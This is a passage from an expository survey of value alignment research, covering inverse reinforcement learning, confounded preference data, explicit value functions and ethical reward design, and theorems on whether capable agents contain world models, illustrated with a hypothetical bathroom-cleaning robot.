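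Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen on a large scale. If enough actions have different effects in the two environments, a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly in one may be practically arbitrary in the other. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on the result of an act as well as on the act and the situation, and it covers only data that depend on average rewards, as policies do. Comparisons of fragments could settle the bathroom case, because somebody could directly compare pouring that ends in gas with pouring that does not. Data from several environments, or from sources with different ambiguities, would also help. A learned reward function can therefore transfer better than a copied habit, but fitting behaviour well in one environment does not guarantee that it will transfer.

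### Separating values from planning

All these results assume that the observer knows how people turn their values into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They represent a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a "planner" that converts any reward function into a policy. The planner includes everything that affects how the person pursues their goals, such as biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The observer sees only the resulting policy:

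p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner would produce π from R. For example, a person who never mixes bleach with another cleaner may fear injury and know that the mixture gives off toxic gas. Or they may not know about the gas and believe that the mixture cleans worse. They could also want to be injured but be so bad at planning that they always choose the safest option. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so observing more of it cannot separate them.

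The difference matters once a robot acts on the inferred values. If the robot infers that the person cares only about clean tiles, and its own model predicts that the mixture cleans better, it will mix the products. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the robot follows, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half the greatest loss any policy could incur.

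A natural reply is that the observer should prefer the simplest explanation, which surely does not involve a person who wants to be injured and always fails. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not help. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Every pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Some absurd pairs come very close to this minimum:

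- The person has no preferences, and their planner produces the same behaviour for any reward function.
- The person wants only to perform exactly the acts that they do perform, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those acts, and always chooses the worst option.

A realistic explanation also has to specify which acts are mistakes and how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for goods, and this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Such details make the realistic pair more complex than the absurd ones. This claim is a conjecture, which the paper supports with examples but does not prove. The problem of reversed values has a firmer basis, since changing the sign of both the reward function and the planner's response to it gives the same behaviour and adds almost no complexity.

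Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of the is-ought problem, but it concerns the step from what people do to what they value, which comes before the step Kim and colleagues question. Developers who assume that machines should share our values would still face this difficulty.

Learning values from behaviour may still be possible despite this result. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that a machine will need similar ones. Asking people about their reasons does not remove the need for assumptions, because their answers are also behaviour and are useful evidence only if people usually report their motives honestly and accurately,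 which must itself be assumed.

Researchers already make such assumptions, most commonly noisy rationality, which excludes the person who always fails to get injured. But people also make systematic errors, and an algorithm that treats these as random noise can mistake a repeated error for a preference. Evans and colleagues instead inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. This works only for biases the researchers thought to include.

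### Confounding in preference data

A further problem with data from real users is that what a user wants can influence both the prompt they write and the rating they give, which makes it a *confounder*. Drug trials guard against confounders by assigning treatments at random, so that patients who receive the drug do not differ systematically from those who do not. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that preference data often lack this safeguard, because users write their own prompts and then rate the answers.

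One of their examples involves doctors and ordinary users of a language model. Doctors ask more specialised questions, which lead to answers full of medical terms, and they like detailed answers more than other users do. The data contain many favourable ratings of technical answers to specialised questions but little evidence about how an ordinary user would rate such an answer, so a reward model may wrongly generalise the doctors' taste to everyone.

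Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied a related problem, correlated features, using a data set of answers scored separately for truthfulness and instruction-following. They labeled pairs of answers using an artificial reward that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, then trained reward models on only the texts and labels. When the differences in the two features were uncorrelated in the training data, a model was 69.3% accurate on new pairs of the same kind and 64.5% accurate on pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. When the correlation in training was 0.9, these figures were 67.6% and 57.8%. Developers would have had little warning of the problem from ordinary test accuracy, which fell by only 1.7 points. The problem is likely to occur in practice, since the correlation between the two features in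 the full data set was 0.63.

To study confounding, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a data set in which people had judged some conversations for helpfulness and others, with very different prompts, for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as how a user who cares about helpfulness would judge answers to a harmful request. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often the user's objective matched the type of prompt in the training data, and gave each reward model the user's objective as an input.

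With no confounding in the training data, a standard model was 60.9% accurate when objective and prompt matched and 60.0% accurate when they did not. When they always matched in training, its accuracy was 64.1% on matched cases and 54.9% on mismatched ones, not far above chance. A modified model, whose training discouraged it from encoding information that would reveal the user's objective, did better when the training data included some mismatched cases. When 90% of training cases matched, it was 58.9% accurate on mismatched ones, compared with 55.9% for the standard model. When all training cases matched, it was 53.5% accurate on mismatched ones, slightly below the standard model.

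For this reason, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar want developers to collect data through targeted interventions. A developer could generate two answers about cleaning mouldy grout that are identical except that one warns against adding ammonia. If people prefer the answer with the warning, the warning is very probably the reason. Developers could also assign prompts to people at random and ask them to explain their choices. In the experiments, accuracy on unfamiliar combinations rose as the training data became less correlated. This supports the general idea, but the experiments did not test these ways of collecting data. They were also easier than real use, where developers usually do not know what each user is trying to achieve.

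### Inferring values from other values

Even perfect inference from behaviour would cover only a small part of what people care about. Most people have never had the chance to show that they do not want a scorpion in their bedroom, yet anyone can predict this about a stranger. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that such predictions are possible because people want many things for the sake of other things. A stranger presumably wants to stay healthy, and a scorpion threatens that. A machine could make the same inference if it modelled the person's reasons as well as their choices.

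This argument builds on Bayesian theory of mind, a method that treats an action as evidence about a person's beliefs and desires together. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Earlier evidence that he hates anchovies makes a mistake more likely. The proposal of de Font-Reaulx is to apply this kind of reasoning to the links between values. The total value V(o) that a person places on an outcome o is:

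V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Impact(o, x) = [ V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o) ] − [ V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o) ]

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, the xᵢ are other outcomes that o affects, and ¬x means x does not happen. P stands for the person's own beliefs about cause and effect, so the impact of o on x is the difference the person expects o to make to x.

The paper's main example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose she scores catching flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0, and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her, even if she places no value on vaccination itself. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth nothing. Conversely, an observer can infer from her decision to get vaccinated that she wants to avoid flu. An ordinary IRL algorithm might instead assign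 reward to vaccination itself, and a robot with that reward function would still try to get her vaccinated after flu had died out.

The same method helps with the person who uses bleach alone. They may never have heard of chloramine and may avoid the mixture only because they think it cleans badly, so their behaviour with the bottles would not reveal that they would object to toxic gas. But if they also wear gloves and keep cleaning products away from children, they probably value health, and a robot could infer the objection from that.

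This partially answers Armstrong and Mindermann. It assumes that people's values mostly fit together rationally, which is the kind of normative assumption they say is needed. If that is roughly right, a few well-established values can help predict many others. But the machine needs a good estimate of the person's beliefs for each link between values, and the paper offers an argument and a formula but no experiments. It also doesn't settle what a machine should do when a value depends on a false belief. If someone wants to smoke only because they think it is harmless, the machine must act either on what they want now or on what they would want if they knew the facts.

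### Learning how people weigh their values

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start from a fixed list of values, such as efficiency and sustainability, and learn two things about them. The first is what each value means in a particular setting, expressed as a reward function. The second is how much weight each person gives to each value. They call the combined result a value system:

R_person(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + …

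To learn what the values mean, they use comparisons that state how much better one course of action serves a value than another, and fit a reward function with the Bradley-Terry formula. The stated strengths show how large the differences are, which error-free comparisons alone would not reveal. To learn the values' weights, they use inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm tries a set of weights, computes the resulting policy, and adjusts the weights until that policy visits the same situations and takes the same actions as often as the person does.

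Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents. In one test, firefighters in a burning building weighed professionalism, which includes not taking reckless risks, against proximity, which means saving people almost regardless of the risk. The method recovered the weights almost exactly, estimating weights of 0.4 and 0.6, for example, as 0.401 and 0.601. More than 99% of the time, the learned value systems also correctly predicted which of two random courses of action an agent would prefer.

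The other test used part of Shanghai's road network, with drivers who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly but often got their weights wrong. One type of driver gave these values weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and the method estimated 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. In this network, roads with short travel times also tend to have low fuel consumption, so drivers who care about time and drivers who care about fuel choose similar routes. The estimated weights still predicted 95% of this driver's preferences between random routes. But if the driver moved to a city where the fastest roads used the most fuel, a robot with the estimated weights could choose routes that the driver would not want.

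*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea from individuals to societies, using clustering to represent the diversity of people's values. Its tests also used synthetic environments.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave the IRL algorithm the correct transition function and the agents' full policies. A real application would have to estimate the policies from a limited number of observed trips. The agents also all understood each value the same way and chose according to a weighted sum, as the method assumes. Real people may disagree about what comfort means, or may refuse to trade some values against others. They also make mistakes. If a driver who cares about saving fuel often takes a wasteful route out of habit, the method will underestimate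 how much sustainability matters to them.

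## How is behaviour derived from an explicit value function?

A system with an explicit value function lists the available actions and chooses the one with the highest expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the scores of its predicted outcomes, with each score weighted by that outcome's probability.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that clean tiles score +1 and an injury scores −100. The cleaning robot can mix the two products, use bleach alone or leave the tiles dirty. The scores are additive, so clean tiles and an injury together score −99. The robot can therefore evaluate each option by multiplying each score by the probability of that result and adding the products.

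| Action | Chance of clean tiles | Chance of injury | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix bleach and ammonia | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.95 − 30 = −29.05 |
| Use bleach alone | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |
| Leave the tiles dirty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot uses bleach alone. Mixing cleans slightly better, but this adds only 0.05 to the score, while the extra risk of injury subtracts 29.9.

Now suppose the robot's model wrongly gives the injury risk of mixing as 0.0005. Mixing then scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so the robot mixes the products even though its values haven't changed. It would make this mistake with any estimate below 0.0015. A harsher penalty would not make it prefer bleach alone. If an injury scored −10,000, mixing would score −4.05 and bleach alone −9.10. The robot would rather leave the tiles dirty than do either, but it would still rank mixing above bleach alone.

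Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, compares a system with an explicit value function to a chess program, which also needs a function to evaluate positions and a search procedure to find out where each move leads. The rules of chess fix what every move does, but a robot's designers have to supply that information for its actions. His example comes from Aesop's fable of the ant, who stores food for the winter, and the grasshopper, who doesn't and has to beg. An ant that reasons from its designer's model may refuse to share, and if the designer never considered guns, the ant will not expect a grasshopper with a gun to shoot it.

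Bench-Capon discusses an alternative from Horty that does not use probabilities. It excludes an action only if some other action does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. This rule would not exclude mixing the cleaners. If the chemicals happened not to react, mixing would give cleaner tiles than bleach alone, so neither option is at least as good in every state.

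### Scoring acts instead of outcomes

Designers can also attach a score to an act itself. The rule "never mix bleach with ammonia" amounts to giving that act a score low enough to rule it out. The robot only has to recognise the act, so the false estimate of 0.0005 would make no difference. But the rule would not stop the robot from mixing bleach with an acidic toilet cleaner.

According to Bench-Capon, the simplest way to build a rule-following agent is to delete the forbidden moves from its list of options. The agent then cannot break the rule, even in an emergency when it should. If an agent follows its rules and causes harm that nobody foresaw, it acted rightly when scored by the rules but wrongly when scored by the consequences.

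The best-known rule-based design is the *ethical governor*, which Ronald Arkin and colleagues developed for autonomous weapons. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, say it is generally considered the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. The governor is a separate component that intercepts any lethal action the weapon's main program proposes. It translates information about the situation into logical statements and checks them against prohibitions and obligations from the laws of war and the mission's rules. It blocks an attack that would break a prohibition or that no obligation calls for.

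The governor uses rules about acts to exclude some options, then predicts outcomes to choose among the rest. In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because a rule prohibited attacks near cultural landmarks, so it did not have to estimate the damage a missile would do. In another, the target was a convoy near a hospital and an apartment building. Attacking the convoy broke no rule, so the governor then predicted the damage from different weapons and release positions. It chose a position that spared both buildings but could kill the occupants of a nearby taxi.

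Even the first stage depends on accurate information. Arkin and colleagues assumed that the weapon could identify its targets correctly, and Dennis and Fisher note that the test scenarios supplied this information in advance. Similarly, a cleaning robot with a perfect rule about ammonia can still apply it wrongly if it misreads the label on the bottle.

Other systems express their rules in deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) considers this logic suitable for ethical systems with well-defined permissions and prohibitions, but not for those that judge acts by their consequences. Some systems fall between these two types, such as ETHAN, a program for unmanned aircraft described by Dennis and Fisher. ETHAN receives several possible plans, each labelled with the principles it would violate, such as "do not collide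 with people", and ranks them by how serious the violations are. The ranking doesn't need probabilities, but another component has to predict the collisions.

The governor design is still in use. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) argues that when a single policy handles both an agent's goals and its moral limits, people cannot see or contest the reasons for its decisions. The GRACE architecture lets any kind of system pursue the goals, but requires a separate moral component that uses explicit, formal reasoning.

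Textbooks on AI generally advise against scoring acts. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) summarises the advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." Of the 19 publications on self-driving cars it reviewed, at least 13 scored particular ways of driving. One penalised changing lanes, which could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. The advice makes sense here because a lane change matters only for its effects. It is less convincing for acts such as breaking a promise, which many people think wrong even when nobody suffers.

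### Building ethical rewards into a learning environment

Developers can also turn the values into rewards for reinforcement learning, so that the trained system does not have to repeat the expected-value calculation whenever it acts. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, divide the developers' work into two steps. *Reward specification* means writing an ethical reward function in addition to the one for the agent's ordinary task. *Ethical embedding* means combining the two so that the policy with the highest total reward is also ethical:

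R = R_task + w × R_ethical

In their example, a simulated agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It receives 20 for arriving and −1 for each step before that. The ethical reward is −1 for throwing the rubbish at another agent and +1 for taking it to a bin, so it scores acts. Three policies can be optimal, depending on the weight w:

| Policy | Expected task reward | Expected ethical reward | Optimal when w is |
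|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish away without regard for the other agent | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Never hit the other agent, but collect less reward for using the bin | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Take the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The last threshold comes from comparing the two bottom rows. The bin policy scores higher when 0.59 + 0.24w > 1.43 + 0.12w, that is, when w > 7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set w to 7.1, and the agent learned to use the bin. They also prove that a large enough weight exists for any finite environment in which ethical behaviour is possible.

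The right weight depends on the environment, because a larger reward for arriving at work would require a larger weight to offset it. Guessing the weight is therefore risky. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) warns that some methods do not guarantee that an agent will keep to its principles when breaking them brings a much larger reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues avoid this risk by calculating the weight, but the calculation requires a full description of the environment.

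Their method gives the ethical reward strict priority, which suits acts that an agent can avoid but is awkward for risks. Suppose the cleaning robot gets a task reward of 1 for clean tiles and an ethical reward of −1 for an injury. Any weight above about 0.17 on the ethical reward makes bleach alone better than mixing. But bleach alone still injures somebody once in every thousand cleanings, so the most ethical policy by this measure is to leave the tiles dirty, and at any weight above 900 the robot would never clean.

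A weighted sum can also hide how violations are distributed. An agent that breaks a rule once in each of ten cleanings has the same average as one that breaks it ten times in one cleaning and never in the other nine. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, studied this problem in Craftax, a survival game where agents could score more by breaking rules, such as by killing harmless animals. They trained some agents on weighted sums. For others, they counted game rewards only while the agent stayed within a fixed number of violations per episode (one play of the game).

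The methods looked the same when Singh and colleagues compared only average reward and average violations. But when the limit was one violation and average rewards were similar, agents with the limit built into their reward averaged 1.04 violations in the worst tenth of their episodes, compared with 2.20 for agents trained on weighted sums. Agents trained with a third method, which adjusted the penalty during training to keep the average within the limit, averaged 1.14.

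The most successful agents still maximised an expected value, E[u(G)], where G is the list of totals from one episode and u is the function that scores them. They scored each episode before averaging, so good episodes could not make up for a bad one.

### Hand-set and modelled rewards

The score of −100 for an injury was a guess, and so are many published rewards. *ME* (Rigley, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reward for a collision ranges from −10 to −1,000 in papers on self-driving cars. Programmers usually choose a number by intuition, then adjust it until the system behaves well. In an experiment the paper cites, experts needed four attempts on average to write an effective reward function for a grid of only 16 squares.

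Rigley and colleagues propose computing rewards from mathematical models that specialists already use, an approach they call modelled ethics. They tested it on three simulated drone tasks, each with five 20 × 20 grids. For each grid they compared one modelled reward function with five hand-set ones, for a total of 90 experiments.

| Task | Hand-set reward | Modelled reward | How the modelled reward performed |
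|---|---|---|---|
| Drop aid in a disaster area | Bonus for crossing badly affected places | Predicted deaths × people affected × cost of damage | Relieved more total damage than the hand-set average in 4 of 5 grids |
| Cross a game reserve | Penalty for scaring animals away | Predicted disturbance to predator and prey populations | Caused no disturbance in any grid; hand-set rewards caused significantly more |
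| Deliver a defibrillator | Penalty for delay | Predicted chance that the patient survives | Beat the hand-set average and equalled the best hand-set results |

The defibrillator task shows how a model can supply the numbers for a value function. In the model, the chance of survival is 0.549 × t^−0.584, where t is the number of minutes before defibrillation. This gives about 37% after two minutes and 21% after five, so an early delay reduces the chance of survival more than a later one of the same length. A constant penalty for each step doesn't capture this difference, but it worked just as well here because the shortest route was best either way. Using a model made much more difference in the game reserve, where the drone's effects were harder to guess.

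The design of the comparison somewhat favours the modelled rewards. In the disaster and defibrillator tasks, Rigley and colleagues judged success by the same quantities they used to compute those rewards. A single programmer wrote all the hand-set functions, and in the disaster task some of these beat the model. There is better evidence that hand-set rewards are unreliable, since their results varied a lot with the numbers the programmer chose.

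A model also does not remove the need for value judgements. Rigley and colleagues decided to treat deaths, people affected and financial damage as equally important, and they set the reward for reaching the destination by hand. The cleaning robot's designers could use a chemical model to estimate how likely an injury is, but they would still have to decide whether an injury is 100 times as bad as clean tiles are good.

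### Can people inspect the values?

One claimed advantage of explicit values is that people can read and check them. Alcaraz and colleagues say that symbolic representations have a clear meaning and make decisions transparent. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends a separate reward for each virtue, to make trade-offs between virtues explicit. Dennis and Fisher point out that people may put up with a satnav that chooses a strange route without explanation, but are less likely to accept a machine that violates their privacy and cannot explain why.

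In the bathroom example, anyone can use the scores of +1 and −100 to work out how much risk the robot would take. If it were certain to clean the tiles, it would accept any risk of injury below 1%, because 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0. Most people would find that limit far too high, and the designers could correct it before the robot cleaned anything. Knox and colleagues recommend this calculation as one of eight checks on a reward function. Most of the driving reward functions they tested failed it, which suggests that designers often publish reward functions without working out how much risk those functions allow.

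Reading the scores would not reveal the false estimate of 0.0005, because that error is in the robot's model. Formal verification, in which engineers prove that a program has a certain property, has a similar limit. One such property, from *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), is that a robot chooses an action that makes it fall into a hole only if every alternative would have led to the robot or a person falling in, or to a person colliding with something. Engineers could prove something similar about the robot that mixes the cleaners, since it does choose the best action according to its own predictions. Dennis and Fisher propose separating the ethical reasoning from the components that assess the situation so that engineers can verify the reasoning by itself, though the engineers would still have to check the assessments.

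### Does the method work in cases that nobody has labelled?

The other claimed advantage is that the system can evaluate actions for which it has no human verdict. Bench-Capon thinks a program with a suitable utility function would quite probably identify consequences better than a person. Suppose the robot considers using bleach, rinsing the tiles thoroughly and then using ammonia. If its model gives this sequence a 0.97 chance of cleaning the tiles and a 0.0012 chance of injury, the expected value is 0.97 − 0.12 = 0.85. The robot would correctly prefer the sequence to bleach alone, even if nobody had judged it.

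This works only if the model's estimates are good and the action is on the robot's list. Dennis and Fisher found that most of the systems they surveyed could only veto or rank plans that another component suggested. If that component never suggests rinsing, the robot cannot choose it.

The value function also has to include every kind of outcome that matters. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward function gives no weight to anything it leaves out. Bleach can ruin a coloured bath mat, and a robot trained on human judgements might have learned that people object to this. The function in the example scores only clean tiles and injuries, so bleach alone would score 0.80 even if the robot's model predicted with certainty that it would ruin the mat.

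## Does an explicit value function require a world model?

A function that scores outcomes contains no information about which actions produce them. Before the cleaning robot can use one, something has to connect each action with its likely results. For example, a designer could install the same value function, with clean tiles at +1 and an injury at −100, in a world where bleach and ammonia react to form a toxic gas and in a world where they don't react and clean better together than apart. The robot should mix them only in the second world. To act well in both, it needs some information about what its actions do, which the value function doesn't provide.

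This argument shows that the robot needs information about consequences, but not that the information must take the form of a world model. A list of good actions would also work. A person writing the list would need to know the chemistry, but the robot could also compile the list itself by trying each action and recording its score.

### Learning by trial and error

Methods that choose by scores or habits learned from past results, without predicting consequences, are called *model-free*. A simple one stores a number Q(a) for each action a. After each attempt, it moves that number a small way towards the score the robot has just received:

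Q(a) ← Q(a) + α × (score − Q(a))

Here α is a small number that sets the step size. If the robot tries all its options often enough, the stored numbers end up close to the expected values in the earlier table (−29.05 for mixing, 0.80 for bleach alone and 0 for leaving the tiles dirty). The robot then uses bleach alone. It has followed an explicit value function correctly while storing only three numbers and no information about gas.

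The roboticist Rodney Brooks defended a more general version of this idea in 1991. He proposed that the world is its own best model, so a machine can act intelligently by repeatedly sensing and responding, without an internal representation of its surroundings. Richens and colleagues think he has been largely supported by later model-free systems that can handle many tasks and environments, but they also cite growing evidence that such systems learn world models implicitly. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) point out that Brooks was criticising representations chosen by human engineers, which leaves open whether successful systems acquire their own.

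Cleaning a bathroom is a bad setting for learning by trial. The robot can discover that mixing is dangerous only by mixing until somebody gets hurt, which takes about three attempts on average if the injury risk is 0.3. Until then, the stored number for mixing will tend to be higher than the one for bleach alone, because mixing cleans the tiles slightly more often.

Smaller risks take far more trials to measure. The previous section compared bleach alone, with an injury risk of 0.001, to a sequence of bleach, rinsing and ammonia, with a risk of 0.0012. To tell these two risks apart with reasonable confidence, the robot would need roughly 200,000 cleanings by each method, which would injure more than 400 people.

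Sensing and responding would not help much either. A robot can avoid a wall because it sees the wall before hitting it, but a gas detector flashes only when there is already gas in the room. The robot could mix one drop of each product outdoors first, but to learn anything from this it would have to predict how a bucketful would behave in a bathroom.

Developers can avoid the injuries by training the robot in a simulator. But a simulator that produces gas when the robot mixes the products is a world model. Even if the finished robot keeps only its stored scores, its training depended on a model of the chemistry. If the programmers left the reaction out of the simulator, the robot would learn to mix the products, just as a planning robot with the same gap in its model would choose to mix them.

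Records of past accidents are a partial exception. A robot could learn its scores from reports about people who mixed cleaning products, without a simulator or any new injuries. However, this works only for actions that people have already tried and reported, and an explicit value function is supposed to cover new actions too.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Even if training does not require a world model, the finished system might contain one. An early argument for this was Conant and Ashby's 1970 "good regulator" theorem, which supposedly showed that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a policy without randomness. That policy could be to do the same thing in every situation, which requires no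 knowledge of the environment.

Their own theorem concerns agents that are competent at many goals, however they were trained. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The transition probabilities never change, the agent has at least two actions, and it can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. The agent is a fixed, deterministic rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action.

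A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals, and its *depth* is the number of goals in it. Goals can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how likely the repair is to work and how easy the engineer is to find.

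The theorem measures competence by a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

Suppose an examiner wants to find p, the probability that pouring ammonia into a bucket with traces of bleach will produce gas. The examiner gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

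- raise the left arm, then pour on ten separate occasions and get gas at most k times
- raise the right arm, then pour on ten separate occasions and get gas more than k times

The arms have no effect on the chemistry, but the robot's first move shows which alternative it is pursuing. The examiner needs to see only that first move, so the robot never has to pour anything. If p is 0.3, the chances of success are:

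| k | Gas at most k times | Gas more than k times | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Right arm |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Right arm |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Left arm |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Left arm |

The examiner increases k until the robot raises its left arm. A robot with no failures does this at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10, or 0.3. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse alternative, but only when it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could therefore switch at k = 2, 3 or 4, giving an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4. The examiner can recover the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state.

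Theorem 1 gives a limit on the error of the estimate p̂:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof relies on a competent agent having to switch near the middle of the distribution of possible results. In N trials, gas appears Np times on average, with variance Np(1 − p). The failure rate limits how unlikely the results on either side of the switching point can be. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, then puts the switching point within √( Np(1 − p) / (1 − δ) ) of Np. Dividing this distance by N bounds the error in the estimated probability. Each trial uses two sub-goals, one for pouring and one for the result, and the first move adds one more, so n = 2N + 1.

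For p = 0.5 and a goal depth of 51, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1 if the agent never fails. With a failure rate of 0.5, the limit rises to √(0.5/25), or about 0.14. With a failure rate of 0.9, the limit is about 0.32, but it falls to 0.1 if the agent maintains that failure rate up to depth 501. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate world model if it has some competence at very long goals.

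The formula overestimates the error for very good agents. An agent with no failures switches exactly at the median number of successes, which is never more than one away from the average. With 25 trials, the error is therefore at most 1/25, or 0.04.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. As the depth of the goals increased from 10 to 600, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 to 0.031 for the agents with the most experience. It fell only from 0.171 to 0.155 for those with the least, presumably because their own information was poor. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so Theorem 1's guarantee did not cover them, but the procedure still worked reasonably well.

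These agents planned with an explicit world model, which the procedure could not access. The experiment therefore shows that an examiner can recover a world model from an agent's choices when the agent has one, but it is not separate evidence that model-free agents acquire one.

### What the agent has to contain

The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition function, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. An enormous table listing the best first move for every goal would pass the examiner's test without predicting anything. The conference version of the paper is titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), but another version's title has "contain" instead of "need", and "contain" is closer to what the theorem proves.

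It also allows large relative errors about rare events. If an action has a 0.001 chance of causing injury, then at depth 51 with no failures the limit on the error is about 0.006, six times the risk itself. The limit falls to 0.001 only at a goal depth of about 2,000. An agent could be competent at fairly long goals and still treat a small but serious risk as zero. Its relative errors about common events have to be smaller. If mixing produces gas 30% of the time, the same agent's choices must imply a probability of at least 0.2, so it could not make the robot's earlier mistake of treating mixing as almost harmless.

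Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent might have to achieve such goals without repeated attempts because of a risk of death, and that it would then need a world model. The cleaning robot is in a similar position because it has to avoid the gas the first time. But the theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible events. Strictly speaking, it covers gas that the robot can clear by opening a window, but not permanent lung damage.

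A variant of the theorem could help designers find errors in a robot's model. If an agent is competent only by the standard of its own world model, which may be wrong, the same procedure recovers that model instead of the true probabilities. A robot whose model treated mixing as almost harmless would raise its left arm even for "gas at most zero times", and a designer who knew the chemistry could spot the mistake. However, this works only if the robot can pursue the examiner's artificial goals, and a robot built only to clean bathrooms might not be able to.

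### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

Theorem 1 gives no useful result for goals of depth one. Theorem 2 covers what Richens and colleagues call *myopic* agents, which care only about the state immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent makes the best choice for every possible set of target states, knowing its policy does not narrow the range of possible values for any individual transition probability.

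The proof works because a myopic agent needs to know only which action is most likely to reach the target. In a world where all actions have the same effects, every choice is equally good, so any policy is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. An examiner who sees the policy cannot rule out this world, and so cannot rule out any value for the probability in question.

A myopic cleaning robot that wants to avoid gas at the next step would need to know that mixing is more likely to produce gas than using bleach alone, but not whether the risk is 30% or 3%. That comparison is information about the world, but too little to count as a world model.

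The theorem also covers only goals that an agent either achieves or doesn't. Graded scores can reveal more, even when only the next step matters. Suppose a designer keeps clean tiles at +1 and gradually increases the penalty for an injury. A robot with accurate information will use bleach alone until the penalty reaches 900, and then leave the tiles dirty. The switching point shows that bleach alone is 900 times as likely to clean the tiles as to injure somebody. To respond correctly to any penalty, a robot would therefore have to represent this ratio, not just which action is safer.

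### One fixed value function

The cleaning robot might have a single value function that never changes. Theorem 1 does not apply in that case, because it requires the examiner to give the agent many goals. Harwood and colleagues measure how much a policy that is optimal for a single reward function reveals about its environment.

They consider an environment with n states and m actions, where the agent always sees the state and chooses its action from that alone. At first, an observer treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. Then the observer learns which policy is optimal. For any reward function that does not give every state the same reward, this provides exactly

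n log₂ m

bits of information about the environment. One bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true.

With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ possible policies. Harwood and colleagues prove that each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Given any two policies and an environment where the first is optimal, swapping the effects of the actions on which they differ creates an environment where the second is optimal. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments to a fraction 1/mⁿ of them.

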